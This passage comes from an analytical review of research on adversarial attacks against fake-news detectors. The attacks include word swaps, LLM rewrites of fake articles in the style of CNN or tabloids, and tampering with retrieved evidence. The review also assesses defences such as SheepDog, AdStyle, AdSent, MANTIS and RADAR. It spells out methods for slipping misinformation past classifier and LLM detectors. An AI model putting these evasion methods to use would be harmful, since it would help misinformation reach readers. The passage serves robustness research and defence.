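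A cap on queries changes that. In *TCAB*, Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022) allowed 500 queries per text when they attacked classifiers for sentiment and abusive language. Several attacks that did well on short texts then failed on texts of more than 1,000 words. This may be why Ali and colleagues found that longer input protects a detector, while Przybyła and colleagues list it as a risk. The two studies also made different comparisons. Ali and colleagues varied how much text a detector read, whereas the long and short texts in BODEGA belong to different tasks. BODEGA's long Twitter threads were the hardest of all to attack when a flip in either direction counted as a success.

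The position of a word also matters. Raj and colleagues let their detectors read at most 512 tokens (words or parts of words), so changes further down a long article had no effect. Inserting ten words from the attack pool at the start of an article flipped 25 percent of the fake TFG articles to "real", three times as many as the 20 careful swaps did, but any reader would notice ten stray words at the top.

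News articles repeat themselves, so changing one word rarely alters the overall message, but it can make a short claim false. In one BODEGA example, the altered claim dates the film *Hannah and Her Sisters* to 1987 instead of 1986, while the Wikipedia passage beside it still gives 1986. A detector that switches from "supported" to "refuted" is therefore correct, but BODEGA counts the switch as a successful attack.

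### How a similarity score passes a changed meaning

Przybyła and colleagues checked by hand how often the attacks changed a text's meaning. They compared the original and altered texts for the 20 highest-scoring attacks in each of four tasks, all by BERT-ATTACK against the weakest victim. In 14 of the 80, the meaning had changed so much that the original label might no longer apply. Eight of these were rumour threads, five were fact-checking claims and one was a news article. The share is probably higher among all successful attacks, because these 80 had the best automatic scores.

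Only one news article is in that count, which may make the news task look safer than it is. In another 13 of the 20 articles, the reviewers found a change that went beyond a synonym but affected only a few minor sentences, and they counted these articles as preserved. One of them originally reported that the Syrian army had retaken all of east Aleppo, but the altered version says south Aleppo. This doesn't affect whether the article is partisan, but if the detector were meant to judge whether the news is true, the attack would have changed a fact it needs to check instead of only disguising the article.

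Part of the problem is that the meaning score is an average over sentences. If an article has 30 sentences, and 29 of them are untouched and rated 1, a reversed sentence rated 0.2 lowers the average only to 0.97. The spelling score doesn't catch small factual changes either, because "1986" and "1987" differ by one character. The measure can also be too low for minor changes. One attack changed less than 1 percent of the characters in news articles, mostly by introducing typos, but received only 0.78 for meaning.

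Similarity between individual words is even less reliable. Many attacks represent each word as a list of numbers based on the contexts it appears in, and accept a replacement if its numbers are close to the original's. Opposites appear in similar contexts, so an attack can swap one for the other. Asthana and colleagues show such an attack changing "the acting is amateurish" to "the acting is enthusiastic". When they had people rate a sample of the successful attacks, the original label still applied to only about half of the sentiment texts and 81 percent of the abusive ones.

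An automated search makes the similarity check miss changes in meaning more often than it would in ordinary text. The search tries hundreds of versions and keeps one that passes the check and flips the detector's verdict, and a version whose meaning has changed may do both. The better a detector understands claims, the more of these flips will be correct responses that the researchers count as failures.

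### Later attacks and current detectors

Later work has built on BODEGA. In 2024 the CheckThat! lab, a competition in misinformation detection, devoted one of its tasks to robustness. Participants submitted altered texts, and the organisers scored them with an extended version of BODEGA. Przybyła has also worked on an attack that uses reinforcement learning to learn from earlier attempts which changes tend to work on a given detector. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024) uses a language model to supply the new wording. The paper tests this newer attack on BODEGA's four tasks and four detectors, but not on any newer detectors.

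The same is true of the most recent result, in which Cristescu and Spînu (2026) ran TextFooler and two other attacks from the 2021 studies against a detector built on RoBERTa, a model from 2019. Subtle single-word changes still fooled it, although adversarial training made it considerably more resistant. Its F1 on unaltered articles was 99 percent, so high that the detector may have learned to recognise the sources, and that alone could make it fragile.

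None of these experiments attacks a large language model that is simply given an article and asked for a verdict. Such a model may return only a label, so the search has no probability to guide it. Its labels can also change by chance, as DeepSeek's did in Lai's test. If a label changed at random once in 100 queries, a search with 200 queries would have an 87 percent chance of encountering at least one such change, even if none of the altered words mattered. Researchers will therefore have to resubmit each altered article several times before they count a flip as a success.

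## Rewriting whole articles with language models

Searching word by word for changes that fool a detector takes hundreds of queries and often leaves typos or odd synonyms. A language model can rewrite a whole article in fluent prose within seconds, for a few cents at most. The attacker doesn't have to query the detector, only guess that it relies on style.

### Fake news in the style of CNN

In *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, Wu, Guo and Hooi (2024) turned this idea into a test that later studies reuse. They had GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, rewrite fake articles in the style of CNN or The New York Times, and real articles in the style of two tabloids, the National Enquirer and The Sun. Each prompt was a single sentence naming the outlet to imitate. A detector built on RoBERTa caught a fake article claiming that cannabis oil treats cancer, but labelled two restyled versions of it "real".

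Pairing each respectable outlet with each tabloid gives four test sets:

| Test set | Fake articles rewritten in the style of | Real articles rewritten in the style of |
|---|---|---|
| A | CNN | National Enquirer |
| B | The New York Times | National Enquirer |
| C | CNN | The Sun |
| D | The New York Times | The Sun |

Every set therefore combines promotion with demotion. Demotion is much less realistic because attackers can seldom edit other people's real articles.

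The articles come from three datasets, each half real and half fake. PolitiFact covers politics and has only 90 test articles. GossipCop covers celebrities and is the dataset Lai used. LUN (Labeled Unreliable News) combines reliable news with a mixture of satire, hoaxes and propaganda. Wu and colleagues ran 13 detectors on these articles, of which ten were trained classifiers and three were language models given just the article and a question. The table shows how many points of F1 the detectors lost on set A.

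| Detector | PolitiFact | GossipCop | LUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten trained classifiers | 9 to 15 | 3 to 6 | 13 to 32 |
| GPT-3.5 | 27 | 17 | 20 |
| InstructGPT | 21 | 9 | 11 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 30 | 28 | 38 |

The drop of 38 percentage points is the worst of 39 results. It comes from an untrained, now very old language model, whose score fell by more than half, from 71.0 to 32.6. Later papers often quote the figure as a general measure of how much the attack weakens detectors, although the trained classifiers' scores barely fell on celebrity news.

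The F1 here is the average of the scores for fake and real articles. On a balanced dataset, random guessing would score about 50, and giving every article the same label would score about 33. LLaMA2's 32.6 on LUN could therefore mean that it had largely stopped distinguishing fake articles from real ones. On GossipCop its score fell to 25.8, which is possible only if it got more than half of the articles wrong.

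Wu and colleagues plausibly attribute the large losses on LUN to the distinctive styles of satire, hoaxes and propaganda, which make a classifier likely to learn style. They add that LUN's training and test articles come from different outlets, but this seems inconsistent with their statement that they split the dataset at random. SheepDog, a detector they trained on restyled articles, withstood the attack much better than the other detectors.

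Rewriting an article disguises it only if its claims stay the same. Wu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 extract the central claim from one version of an article and judge whether the other version supported it. It did in 86 to 89 percent of cases, so in up to one pair in seven, either the claim had changed or GPT-3.5 misjudged the pair. In their own example, a fake article's headline says that the police "BUSTED" one of Barack Obama's daughters, while the sober version is headed "Malia Obama's Recent Activities Raise Concerns". The sober headline drops the most clearly false claim, so it would be reasonable for a detector to rate it as less suspicious.

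They report this check only for rewrites in an objective tone. Sensational rewrites carry the opposite risk, because a model that exaggerates a true story may make it false, and "fake" would then be the correct label.

### Confidence under attack

A platform could limit the damage by sending articles to a human reviewer whenever the detector is unsure, but this works only if the detector is less confident when it is wrong. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (Singh, Goyal and Sharma, 2026) tested this on Wu's four sets, using three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters that had not been trained for the task. Each model read an article and answered A or B to label it "real" or "fake". The study assigned the letters at random so that a preference for "A" couldn't distort the result. A model's confidence was the probability it gave to its answer.

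The table gives each model's accuracy on the original articles and on whichever of the four sets hurt it most.

| Model | LUN | PolitiFact | GossipCop |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 86.9% → 37.1% | 74.4% → 33.3% | 59.6% → 32.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.7% → 40.7% | 76.7% → 32.2% | 62.3% → 31.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 77.3% → 40.3% | 74.4% → 36.7% | 58.5% → 35.7% |

All nine results under the strongest attack are worse than guessing, even allowing for sampling error, but the PolitiFact set is too small for its exact figures to be reliable. On the original GossipCop articles, the models did little better than guessing, so Singh and colleagues are too generous in calling them competent judges of the original articles.

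To measure whether confidence matches accuracy, Singh and colleagues used the expected calibration error (ECE). They sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence, took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy of group − average confidence of group|

Suppose a detector labels 100 articles. It is 95 percent confident about 60 of them and gets 54 right, which is 90 percent. It is 75 percent confident about the other 40 and gets 24 right, which is 60 percent. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.09. Now suppose an attack leaves its confidence unchanged, but it gets only 27 of the 60 and 16 of the 40 right. Accuracy falls from 78 to 43 percent, and the ECE rises to 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.44. (A low ECE doesn't make a detector good. One that guesses and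 reports 50 percent confidence every time scores a perfect 0.)

LLaMA's expected calibration error (ECE) was close to perfect on the original LUN articles, at 0.016, but averaged about 0.335 over the four attacked sets. ECE rose by between 0.23 and 0.35 in all nine combinations of model and dataset.

Singh and colleagues also used the logit lens, a technique that converts the network's internal state after each layer into a provisional answer. In the 32-layer models, an answer emerges at around layer 22. On original articles, the models' confidence first rises above their accuracy, and the last few layers bring it back down. Those layers fail to close the gap between confidence and accuracy on restyled articles, though the analysis doesn't explain why.

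Under attack, LLaMA's accuracy on LUN fell by 38 points, while its average confidence in its final answers probably fell by only a few. The paper describes the models as just as confident as before, with confidence near 0.95 in the upper layers, but its ECE figures imply a small drop for the final answer. ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and overall accuracy. LLaMA's accuracy averaged 49 percent over the four attacked sets, with an ECE of 0.335, so its average confidence was at most about 0.82, compared with between 0.85 and 0.89 on the originals. A rule that sent only low-confidence answers to a reviewer would still have missed many of the errors.

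### Sober fakes or sensational truths

Wu and colleagues stress the danger of fake news written in the style of CNN, but Singh and colleagues conclude that nearly all the damage comes from sensational and emotional rewrites. If both are right about the same detectors, something in the tests must make their findings appear to conflict.

The second conclusion comes from a separate experiment on the datasets' training articles. Wu's team had already used GPT-3.5 to rewrite each article in four tones: objective, neutral, sensational and emotionally triggering. Singh and colleagues compared the models' answers on each original and its rewrites. The objective and neutral rewrites changed the ECE by between −0.03 and +0.10. The sensational and emotionally triggering ones raised it by 0.22 to 0.40 and cut accuracy to between 58 and 83 percent of its original value. A 512-token limit on GPT-3.5's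 output also shortened long articles, but it did so in all four tones, so it can't explain the difference.

In this experiment, both real and fake articles become more lurid. If a model labelled every lurid article "fake", it would still be right about all the fake ones, and its accuracy would be 50 percent. Given the accuracies in the table above, that is 56 to 85 percent of the models' original accuracy, very close to what Singh and colleagues measured. The match is only approximate because the table describes the test articles. The most likely explanation is that lurid wording made the models reject true stories and did little or nothing to help false ones, which is of no use to a publisher of fake news.

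Rewrites in sober tones may be more harmful than they appear, for a similar reason. Suppose a detector catches 80 of 100 fake articles and accepts 80 of 100 real ones. After all 200 are rewritten in a sober tone, it catches 65 of the fakes and accepts 95 of the real articles. Accuracy is still 80 percent, but the number of fakes that get through has risen from 20 to 35. Detecting this change requires separate error counts for real and fake articles, which Singh and colleagues leave to future work.

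The four test sets give only a partial answer. Sets A and C share their CNN-style fakes and differ only in the tabloid that GPT-3.5 imitated for the real articles. LLaMA labelled about 37 percent of LUN articles correctly on sets A and B, and about 59 percent on C and D. Since half of each set is real, a 22-point difference overall means a 44-point difference on the real articles. LLaMA must therefore have labelled at least 44 percent of the real articles in National Enquirer style as fake.

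By the same arithmetic, LLaMA caught somewhere between 18 and 74 percent of the fakes after the CNN treatment, compared with at least 74 percent of the originals. The treatment may therefore have had almost no effect on this model, or it may have hidden most of the fake news from it.

Wu's trained classifiers show the same pattern. RoBERTa's F1 on LUN was 52.5 on set A, and replacing the National Enquirer with The Sun raised it to 68.3. Replacing CNN with The New York Times changed it by about one point. This confirms that much of the attack's measured strength comes from restyling real news, the less realistic half of the attack. Restyling fake news as sober reporting could still be effective, since CNN's and The New York Times's styles may disguise it equally well.

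Singh and colleagues also raise the possibility that lurid rewrites are unusual text on which a model would do badly at any task. They propose asking the same models to identify the topic of the same rewrites, which would be a good control, but they haven't done it. Confusion could contribute to the results on the strongest test sets but can't fully explain them, because accuracy fell to 37 percent and a confused model should drop only to 50. All the rewrites also come from GPT-3.5, whose sensational prose may be unusually uniform. A newer model told to write like a tabloid might produce rewrites that are harder to recognise.

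### Rewriting only the fake articles

Mehdiyev (2026), in *Vulnerability of Fake News Detectors under Flagship LLM Laundering*, avoids the mixture by leaving the real articles unchanged. The study also uses much newer models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 1,000 fake political articles from 2016 and 2017 and had one attempt to restate each article in a different style while keeping its claim. The prompt didn't specify an outlet or tone. Gemini declined to rewrite a small share of the most partisan articles, and the other two models rewrote nearly all of them.

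Three language models then judged whether each rewrite kept the original claim, and by majority vote at least 99 percent did. Two of the judges were also rewriters, so this check isn't fully independent. The final test used the 906 articles whose claim was kept in all three versions, along with 906 unaltered real ones. The table shows the F1 for fake articles.

| Detector | Original fakes | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
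|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies, logistic regression | 0.977 | 0.857 | 0.916 | 0.856 |
| Word frequencies, support vector machine | 0.996 | 0.936 | 0.975 | 0.955 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.987 | 0.908 | 0.929 | 0.857 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 0.985 | 0.894 | 0.738 | 0.863 |

The real articles are the same in every column, so each drop comes entirely from fakes that the detector missed. DeBERTa's score of 0.738 corresponds to catching about 59 percent of the Claude versions, down from at least 97 percent of the originals. About four in ten false stories got through, although the attacker made only one attempt and knew nothing about the detector. The support vector machine, a simple classifier based on word and word-pair counts, missed only about 12 percent in its worst case.

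This is the clearest evidence that rewriting works for promotion, at least against trained classifiers. It also casts some doubt on the idea that rewriting works simply by making articles sound calm. All three rewriters shortened the sentences, halved the number of exclamation marks and removed a third to a half of words such as "definitely". But Claude's versions were slightly more negative in sentiment than the originals, and they fooled DeBERTa far more often than Gemini's, which were close to neutral.

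Mehdiyev concludes that larger detectors are more vulnerable, citing DeBERTa as the largest of the four. But by the paper's figures RoBERTa is larger, with 355 million parameters to DeBERTa's 304 million, and it held up better. The results give no reason to choose a detector because it is small.

The main weakness is the dataset. Scores of 98 percent or more on the originals suggest that the detectors had learned the habits of certain outlets, which any thorough rewrite would disturb. The paper also doesn't make clear whether the detectors had seen the tested originals in training, which would inflate the scores before the attack. And as Mehdiyev concedes, part of the fall may reflect changes in English between 2017 and 2026. A detector trained on recent articles, many of them written with the help of language models, might do better or worse.

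### Paraphrasing without a target style

An attacker can also ask for a plain paraphrase. Das and Dodge (2025), in *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering*, used GPT, Llama and Pegasus, an older paraphrasing model, to reword real and fake texts, then tested 17 trained detectors on the results. On short texts about COVID-19, the losses were modest. GPT's paraphrases lowered F1 by 1 to 5 points and Pegasus's by 3 to 7. BERT's F1, for instance, fell from 93.0 to 92.2 with GPT and to 87.7 with Pegasus.

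Pegasus fooled the detectors most, but its rewrites were also furthest from the original meaning by an automatic measure of similarity, so some of its success may come from corrupting the text. GPT kept closest to the meaning and fooled the detectors least. The study also used the LIAR dataset with its original six grades of truth, but the detectors scored only 17 to 26 percent on the unaltered statements, which is too low to show the effect of rewriting.

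Das and Dodge suspect that paraphrasing misleads detectors by changing a text's emotional tone. In one example, paraphrasing turned a warning of a COVID "hoax" into a friendly tip about checking accuracy, and BERT's classification changed. Their main evidence is two such examples, and by their measure only about 7 percent of GPT's COVID-19 paraphrases changed the tone substantially. *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks* (2026) tests the idea more directly, with rewrites meant to change the sentiment.

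These losses are much smaller than most of those in Wu's tests. The texts, detectors and rewriters all differ, so asking for an outlet's style may not explain the gap. A short text also gives a paraphraser less to change. In *Exposing Pink Slime Journalism* (2025), rephrasing significantly weakened detectors of "pink slime", the formulaic articles of sites that pose as local newspapers. Nobody fact-checked those articles for the study, so it tests whether a detector recognises a kind of outlet rather than false news.

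### Recent commercial models

Lai tested four models, the most capable that anyone has tested with restyled news. Lai measured their false alarms and also had DeepSeek-V3.2 rewrite 50 real entertainment stories as hard news. If the models judged entertainment stories less credible because of their style, they should have judged the rewrites more credible.

| Model | Called fake before | Called fake after | Errors corrected | New errors |
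|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11 of 50 | 16 of 50 | 2 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 1 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 0 | 1 |

GPT-5.2's false alarm rate rose from 22 to 32 percent, while the other models' rates barely changed. The rise is weak evidence that sober wording backfires. GPT-5.2 changed its label for nine stories, seven of them from correct to incorrect, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 18 percent of the time. Some of the nine labels might have changed on a rerun without rewriting, as many of DeepSeek's did. The rewrites were also 40 percent shorter and, by an automatic count, kept only about half of the original names. A story with fewer names and details may well look less credible.

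For these models, the experiment does rule out a large and dependable benefit from sounding like hard news. But it includes no fake articles, so it provides little evidence about promotion, and it includes no real articles rewritten to sound lurid. Nobody in this line of research has yet tested how many fake articles a current commercial model catches before and after a sober rewrite. Such a test would need stories too recent for the model to have seen in training. Most of the articles in these datasets are from the 2010s, and a large model may recognize a famous hoax from its training data, however soberly someone retells it.

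The research paper *Credibility Drift Attacks*, whose figures are available only through a summary by the consultancy OwnYourAI, tested smaller edits made by a language model. It applied ten kinds of edit to political news and counted how often a language model changed its verdict on whether the news was believable. Making the sources vaguer changed the most verdicts, 41 percent on one dataset and 63 percent on another. Toning down the language changed about 24 percent on both. But merely removing remarks in brackets changed 22 and 27 percent, so much of the effect may be the model's ordinary inconsistency. The result for vaguer sources is also the least convincing as an attack, because a reader should believe a story less when its sources become vague.

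Rewriting can also hinder detectors that look up evidence, even though they should depend less on style. *Drifting Away from Truth* used 16,000 news items with varied wording and presentation to test systems that judge text and images together. The variety disturbed the models' reasoning and made the evidence they retrieved less relevant or lower in quality.

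## Training and equipping detectors to withstand rewriting

If rewriting fools a detector because it relies on style, one remedy is adversarial training, which means training the detector on manipulated articles with their correct labels. A false story written in the style of CNN is still labeled "fake", so treating a sober style as a sign of truth no longer reduces the detector's training error.

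### SheepDog's three versions of each article

Wu and colleagues built their detector SheepDog this way. For every training article, GPT-3.5 writes one version in a sober tone and one in a lurid tone. RoBERTa then outputs a probability for the original and both rewrites, and training minimises the sum of three penalties:

L = L_news + L_style + L_attr

L_news is the ordinary penalty for mislabelling the original. L_style measures how far the outputs for the two rewrites are from the output for the original. It is an average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If a fake story gets a 0.9 probability of being fake and its sober rewrite gets only 0.4, L_style is large, and training pulls the two outputs together. A detector that gave every article the same output would have an L_style of zero, so L_news is needed to keep the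 labels right. For L_attr, GPT-3.5 picks which of four faults each fake article has, such as a lack of credible sources, and SheepDog learns to predict those picks.

The table compares the F1 scores of SheepDog and plain RoBERTa on unaltered articles and on the test set that combines CNN-style fakes with National Enquirer-style real news.

| Dataset | RoBERTa, unaltered | SheepDog, unaltered | RoBERTa, restyled | SheepDog, restyled |
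|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact | 87.4 | 88.4 | 76.2 | 81.0 |
| GossipCop | 74.1 | 75.8 | 71.0 | 74.5 |
| LUN | 82.1 | 93.0 | 52.5 | 85.6 |

SheepDog improves results on unaltered news, but it closes less than half of the gap on PolitiFact. Nearly all of its benefit comes from the rewrites. Without them, F1 on the restyled LUN articles drops back to 53.3, while leaving out the list of faults lowers it only to 84.8.

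The test favours SheepDog, because GPT-3.5 wrote both the training rewrites and the attack. SheepDog's score depends heavily on how closely the two match. It scored about 86 on the restyled LUN articles when "sensational" was the only lurid tone in training, but about 77 when the only one was "emotionally triggering". The sensational tone is presumably closer to National Enquirer prose.

### Searching for harder rewrites, or removing the tone

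SheepDog's four tones are fixed in advance, so a detector may memorise them. *Adversarial Style Augmentation via Large Language Model for Robust Fake News Detection* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to search for new tones. Its method, AdStyle, trains the detector in ten rounds. In each round, the language model receives earlier rewriting instructions with their scores and proposes 30 new ones. AdStyle tries each instruction on 30 training articles and scores it by how close the detector's ROC AUC comes to 0.5, the level of random guessing. It then picks three instructions that confuse the detector, preserve the articles' meaning and differ from one another, and trains the detector on the resulting rewrites. The search soon produced tones closer to horror fiction than to news writing.

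On PolitiFact, AdStyle raised the average ROC AUC from 0.855 to 0.940 on restyled articles and from 0.936 to 0.946 on unaltered ones. Choosing three of the 30 instructions at random did almost as well on restyled articles, at 0.930. The AUC was 0.883 when the language model wasn't given the scores of earlier instructions, so the search for instructions seems to matter more than how the three are selected.

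The attack was milder than the one on SheepDog because each test rewrote all the articles in one outlet's style, so real and fake articles never swapped styles. ROC AUC also doesn't measure how many restyled fakes fall below the detector's threshold.

*Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks* proposes AdSent, a detector that removes the tone from articles instead of varying it. A language model rewrites every training article neutrally, and the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 is trained on the results. Each new article is rewritten the same way before AdSent labels it.

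The paper's own attack rewrites fake articles in a positive tone and real ones in a negative tone. It cut RoBERTa's F1 on PolitiFact by 21.5 points and SheepDog's by 11.5. Some of that loss may have occurred because the rewriting changed facts as well as tone. An expert compared ten negative rewrites with their originals and found that three had changed a fact, mostly by altering a quotation.

A neutral tone was the better disguise. Before any training, Llama caught 267 of 792 fake GossipCop articles, but it missed 128 of those after they were rewritten in a neutral tone. It also caught 62 neutral rewrites whose originals it had missed, so the total caught fell only to 201. Counting only the articles Llama stopped catching would have made the disguise look about twice as effective as it was.

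On neutralised articles, AdSent's F1 was 87.8 for PolitiFact and 78.3 for GossipCop, against 83.0 and 39.6 for SheepDog. The 39.6 is hard to believe, because it comes from a single run and means that SheepDog labelled 93 percent of the real articles "fake" despite having trained on neutral rewrites of real news. On unaltered PolitiFact articles both detectors score 89.9, so AdSent's extra robustness does not reduce its performance there, but it does require the additional step of rewriting every incoming article.

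### Training on the worst of six versions

*MANTIS* (2026) combines several kinds of change and picks the most damaging one for each article. GPT-5-mini first writes six versions of every training article, without being told whether it is real or fake. Two versions change the writing style to that of a mainstream newsroom or a tabloid, and two make the emotion neutral or more intense. The last two change what the paper calls dissemination framing, so that the article reads either as useful public information or as a bid for clicks and shares. All six are supposed to keep the original claims, and in a hand check of 60 pairs from three datasets, 58 did.

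At each training step, the detector calculates its loss on all six versions. This is the usual training penalty, −ln p if the correct label gets probability p. The version with the highest loss joins the original in the objective:

L = λ × (average loss on the originals) + (1 − λ) × (average loss on the worst versions)

The weight λ is 0.714 for GossipCop and 0.75 for PolitiFact, so the original counts two and a half to three times as much as the worst version.

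Take an invented fake article for which the detector gives these probabilities:

| Version | Probability of "fake" | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Mainstream newsroom | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Tabloid | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Neutral emotion | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Intense emotion | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Public information | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| Bid for attention | 0.85 | 0.16 |

The public-information version has the highest loss. With λ = 0.75, the article contributes 0.75 × 0.22 + 0.25 × 1.20, or about 0.47. If the version were picked at random, the article would contribute 0.29 on average, and half the time the detector would already handle the chosen version better than the original. Suppose training then raises the probability of the correct label to 0.65 for the public-information version and 0.50 for the newsroom version. Their losses are now 0.43 and 0.69, so the next step trains on the newsroom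 version.

The test rewrites every fake article in the three respectable styles (newsroom, neutral, public information) and every real article in the three lurid styles. The main measure is the share of correctly classified articles that the detector gets wrong after at least one of the three rewrites. On GossipCop, this share was 5.06 percent for MANTIS and 8.61 percent for SheepDog, the best rival. On PolitiFact, it was 7.51 percent for MANTIS and 8.64 percent for AdSent.

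The PolitiFact result means very little because the test has only 90 articles. AdSent judged 81 correctly and the changes flipped seven of those, while MANTIS lost about six of 84, averaged over three runs. The GossipCop test has 1,584 articles, and the figures work out to roughly 104 flipped articles for SheepDog and 63 for MANTIS.

Even on GossipCop the comparison is uneven, because MANTIS had trained on the same six kinds of rewrite and uses the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, while SheepDog uses the much smaller RoBERTa. A fairer comparison changes only the training. Llama trained on original articles alone had a flip rate of 9.13 percent on GossipCop. Adding a random version of each article lowered the rate only to 8.95 percent, but adding the worst version lowered it to 5.06 percent. This is good evidence that choosing the worst version matters, at least against familiar kinds of attack.

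Training on rewritten articles alongside the originals didn't hurt performance on unaltered news. F1 on the original GossipCop articles was 78.6, compared with 77.7 for the model trained on originals alone. Dropping the originals from the training objective lowered F1 to 75.2.

A low flip rate doesn't show how many articles the detector got wrong before any attack. MANTIS mislabels about 21 percent of unaltered GossipCop articles, far more than the attacks flip. The flip rate also combines promotion and demotion, and *MANTIS* doesn't report the two separately.

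### Why resistance to one kind of change need not carry over

A detector may judge an article correctly after one change and wrongly after another. *MANTIS* looked at articles that an untrained Llama 3.1 judged correctly until exactly one of three changes (style, emotion or framing) flipped the label. The change responsible was style for 41 articles, emotion for 42 and framing for 82.

The paper's other figures imply that at least one change flipped the model's verdict on about 309 articles, so more than half of these were vulnerable to only one kind of change. Making the model completely immune to style changes would have protected 41 of them and left the other 268 vulnerable. However, the model classified only 56 percent of the unaltered articles correctly. Many of its correct answers were probably lucky guesses that almost any edit could change, which would make its weaknesses look more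 separate than they are.

Trained detectors show the same pattern more clearly. On PolitiFact, changing the emotion left RoBERTa's F1 at about 90, while changing the framing lowered it to 81. SheepDog, which was trained on changes of tone, fell from 88 to 76 when the framing changed. The test set is small, but a drop of that size is unlikely to be chance.

The study also tested DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a 2026 model that received only the article and a question. It judged 73 of the 90 PolitiFact articles correctly, but 18 of those 73 labels flipped under at least one change. So newer general-purpose models aren't necessarily safe, although some of the 18 labels might have flipped on a rerun even without a change.

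### Rewrites outside the training set

Six versions can't cover everything an attacker might try. *MANTIS* therefore tried its detector on the four outlet-style test sets made for SheepDog, which GPT-3.5 had written with different instructions. F1 on PolitiFact was as follows:

| Detector | Set A | Set B | Set C | Set D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SheepDog | 81.0 | 79.9 | 82.4 | 81.2 |
| AdSent | 85.5 | 84.4 | 87.7 | 86.6 |
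| MANTIS | 82.0 | 83.0 | 88.6 | 87.7 |

SheepDog comes last on all four sets, although they test the attack it was designed for. AdSent, trained for changes of sentiment, beats MANTIS on the two sets with National Enquirer-style real news, and MANTIS is about one article ahead on the other two. Some robustness clearly transfers, but MANTIS scored 93.5 on the unaltered articles and between 5 and 12 points lower on those altered by an unfamiliar rewriter.

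In a harder test, MANTIS and AdSent trained on English celebrity news and then labelled 1,350 Chinese posts from the social media platform Weibo. Adversarial changes to the posts flipped 18.8 percent of MANTIS's correct verdicts and 29.4 percent of AdSent's. MANTIS needed 0.17 hours of GPU time, against 14 hours for AdSent, which had to rewrite every post first.

On this material, however, training made the detector steadier under attack but less accurate on unaltered posts. MANTIS correctly classified only 61 percent of unaltered posts, compared with 67 percent for the same Llama model without any training. Under attack, MANTIS stayed close to 60 percent, while the untrained model fell to 36 percent with the new framing.

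None of these four detectors has been tested against an attacker who keeps rewriting until the label flips. The tests use one rewrite of each kind, prepared in advance, whereas a real publisher could try many kinds of change beyond the six tested. Defenders could retrain regularly on new rewrites, but they would always be reacting to attacks that had already worked.

### Why these rewrites don't teach fact tampering

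SheepDog, AdStyle, AdSent and MANTIS all assume that a rewrite keeps the article's claims and therefore its label. If T(x) is a rewrite of article x, training pushes the detector f to give the same answer for T(x) as for x, so it learns to ignore the differences that rewriting introduces.

To catch fact tampering, by contrast, a detector must learn to label nearly identical texts differently. "Council delays bridge repairs" and "Council cancels bridge repairs" have the same style and framing and differ by only one word. The training data contains no such pairs. Even if it did, neither sentence shows what the council decided, so a text-only detector could at best memorise the pair. Schuster and colleagues trained a detector on negated articles, but it largely failed to spot them.

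Training for consistency might even make tampering easier. A detector that has learned to give the same output for many wordings of a story could also give the same output when an edit adds or removes "not". Nobody has tested this for any of the four, though running scripted edits like Flores and Hao's on them would be a simple way to do it.

### Adding retrieved news

A detector needs something to compare a changed fact with in order to judge it. *RADAR* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines adversarial training on tampered articles with a search of other news. A small language model, the generator, alters facts in each of 500 real articles, such as a name, a number or the outcome of an event. The detector, built on DeBERTa, trains on these fakes and on 500 real articles.

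The generator then gets written feedback on its failures, listing the words that most influenced the detector, the likely reasons the detector caught the fake, and suggestions for writing a better one. The process repeats for five rounds, so the detector gets increasingly difficult examples.

Both sides can retrieve passages from a collection of about 811,000 news articles from the same period. The detector uses the three closest passages as evidence, and the generator uses its passages only as examples of realistic news writing. The collection leaves out the original article and everything else from its outlet to avoid an easy match. The table gives the detector's ROC AUC with each of three generators.

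| Who retrieves news | Qwen3-4B | Gemma 3-4B | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Generator only | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Detector only | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Both | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

Giving the detector evidence raises ROC AUC by 0.06 to 0.15, and giving the generator better models of news writing raises it by 0.02 to 0.10. Ma and colleagues didn't repeat the training with different random seeds, so the smaller gains may be noise, but evidence helps with all three generators.

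The results are still modest. At a ROC AUC of 0.75, the detector ranks the fake article as less suspicious than the real one in a quarter of all fake-real pairs. On fakes written by GPT-5.3 Instant, which was not used in training, ROC AUC was about 0.69 with retrieval and 0.60 without. A larger language model that searches the live web might do much better, given Meng and colleagues' high detection rates for tampered headlines, but it could also find the original story, which RADAR's collection leaves out.

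Retrieval helped only when it found something relevant. For articles that shared little wording with the retrieved passages, ROC AUC was 0.61 with or without them, so retrieval can't help with a story that no other outlet has covered. For the rest, retrieval raised ROC AUC by 0.09 to 0.11. Near-identical passages helped barely more than moderately similar ones, which suggests the detector does more than look for a matching copy.

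### When the retrieved evidence is polluted

An attacker can't change what honest outlets publish but can add to what a search finds. The attacker's extra copies hardly stand out because copying is so common in news. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) found that 18.9 percent of 200,000 English articles had near-copies from another outlet, mostly because of news agencies, shared ownership and syndication.

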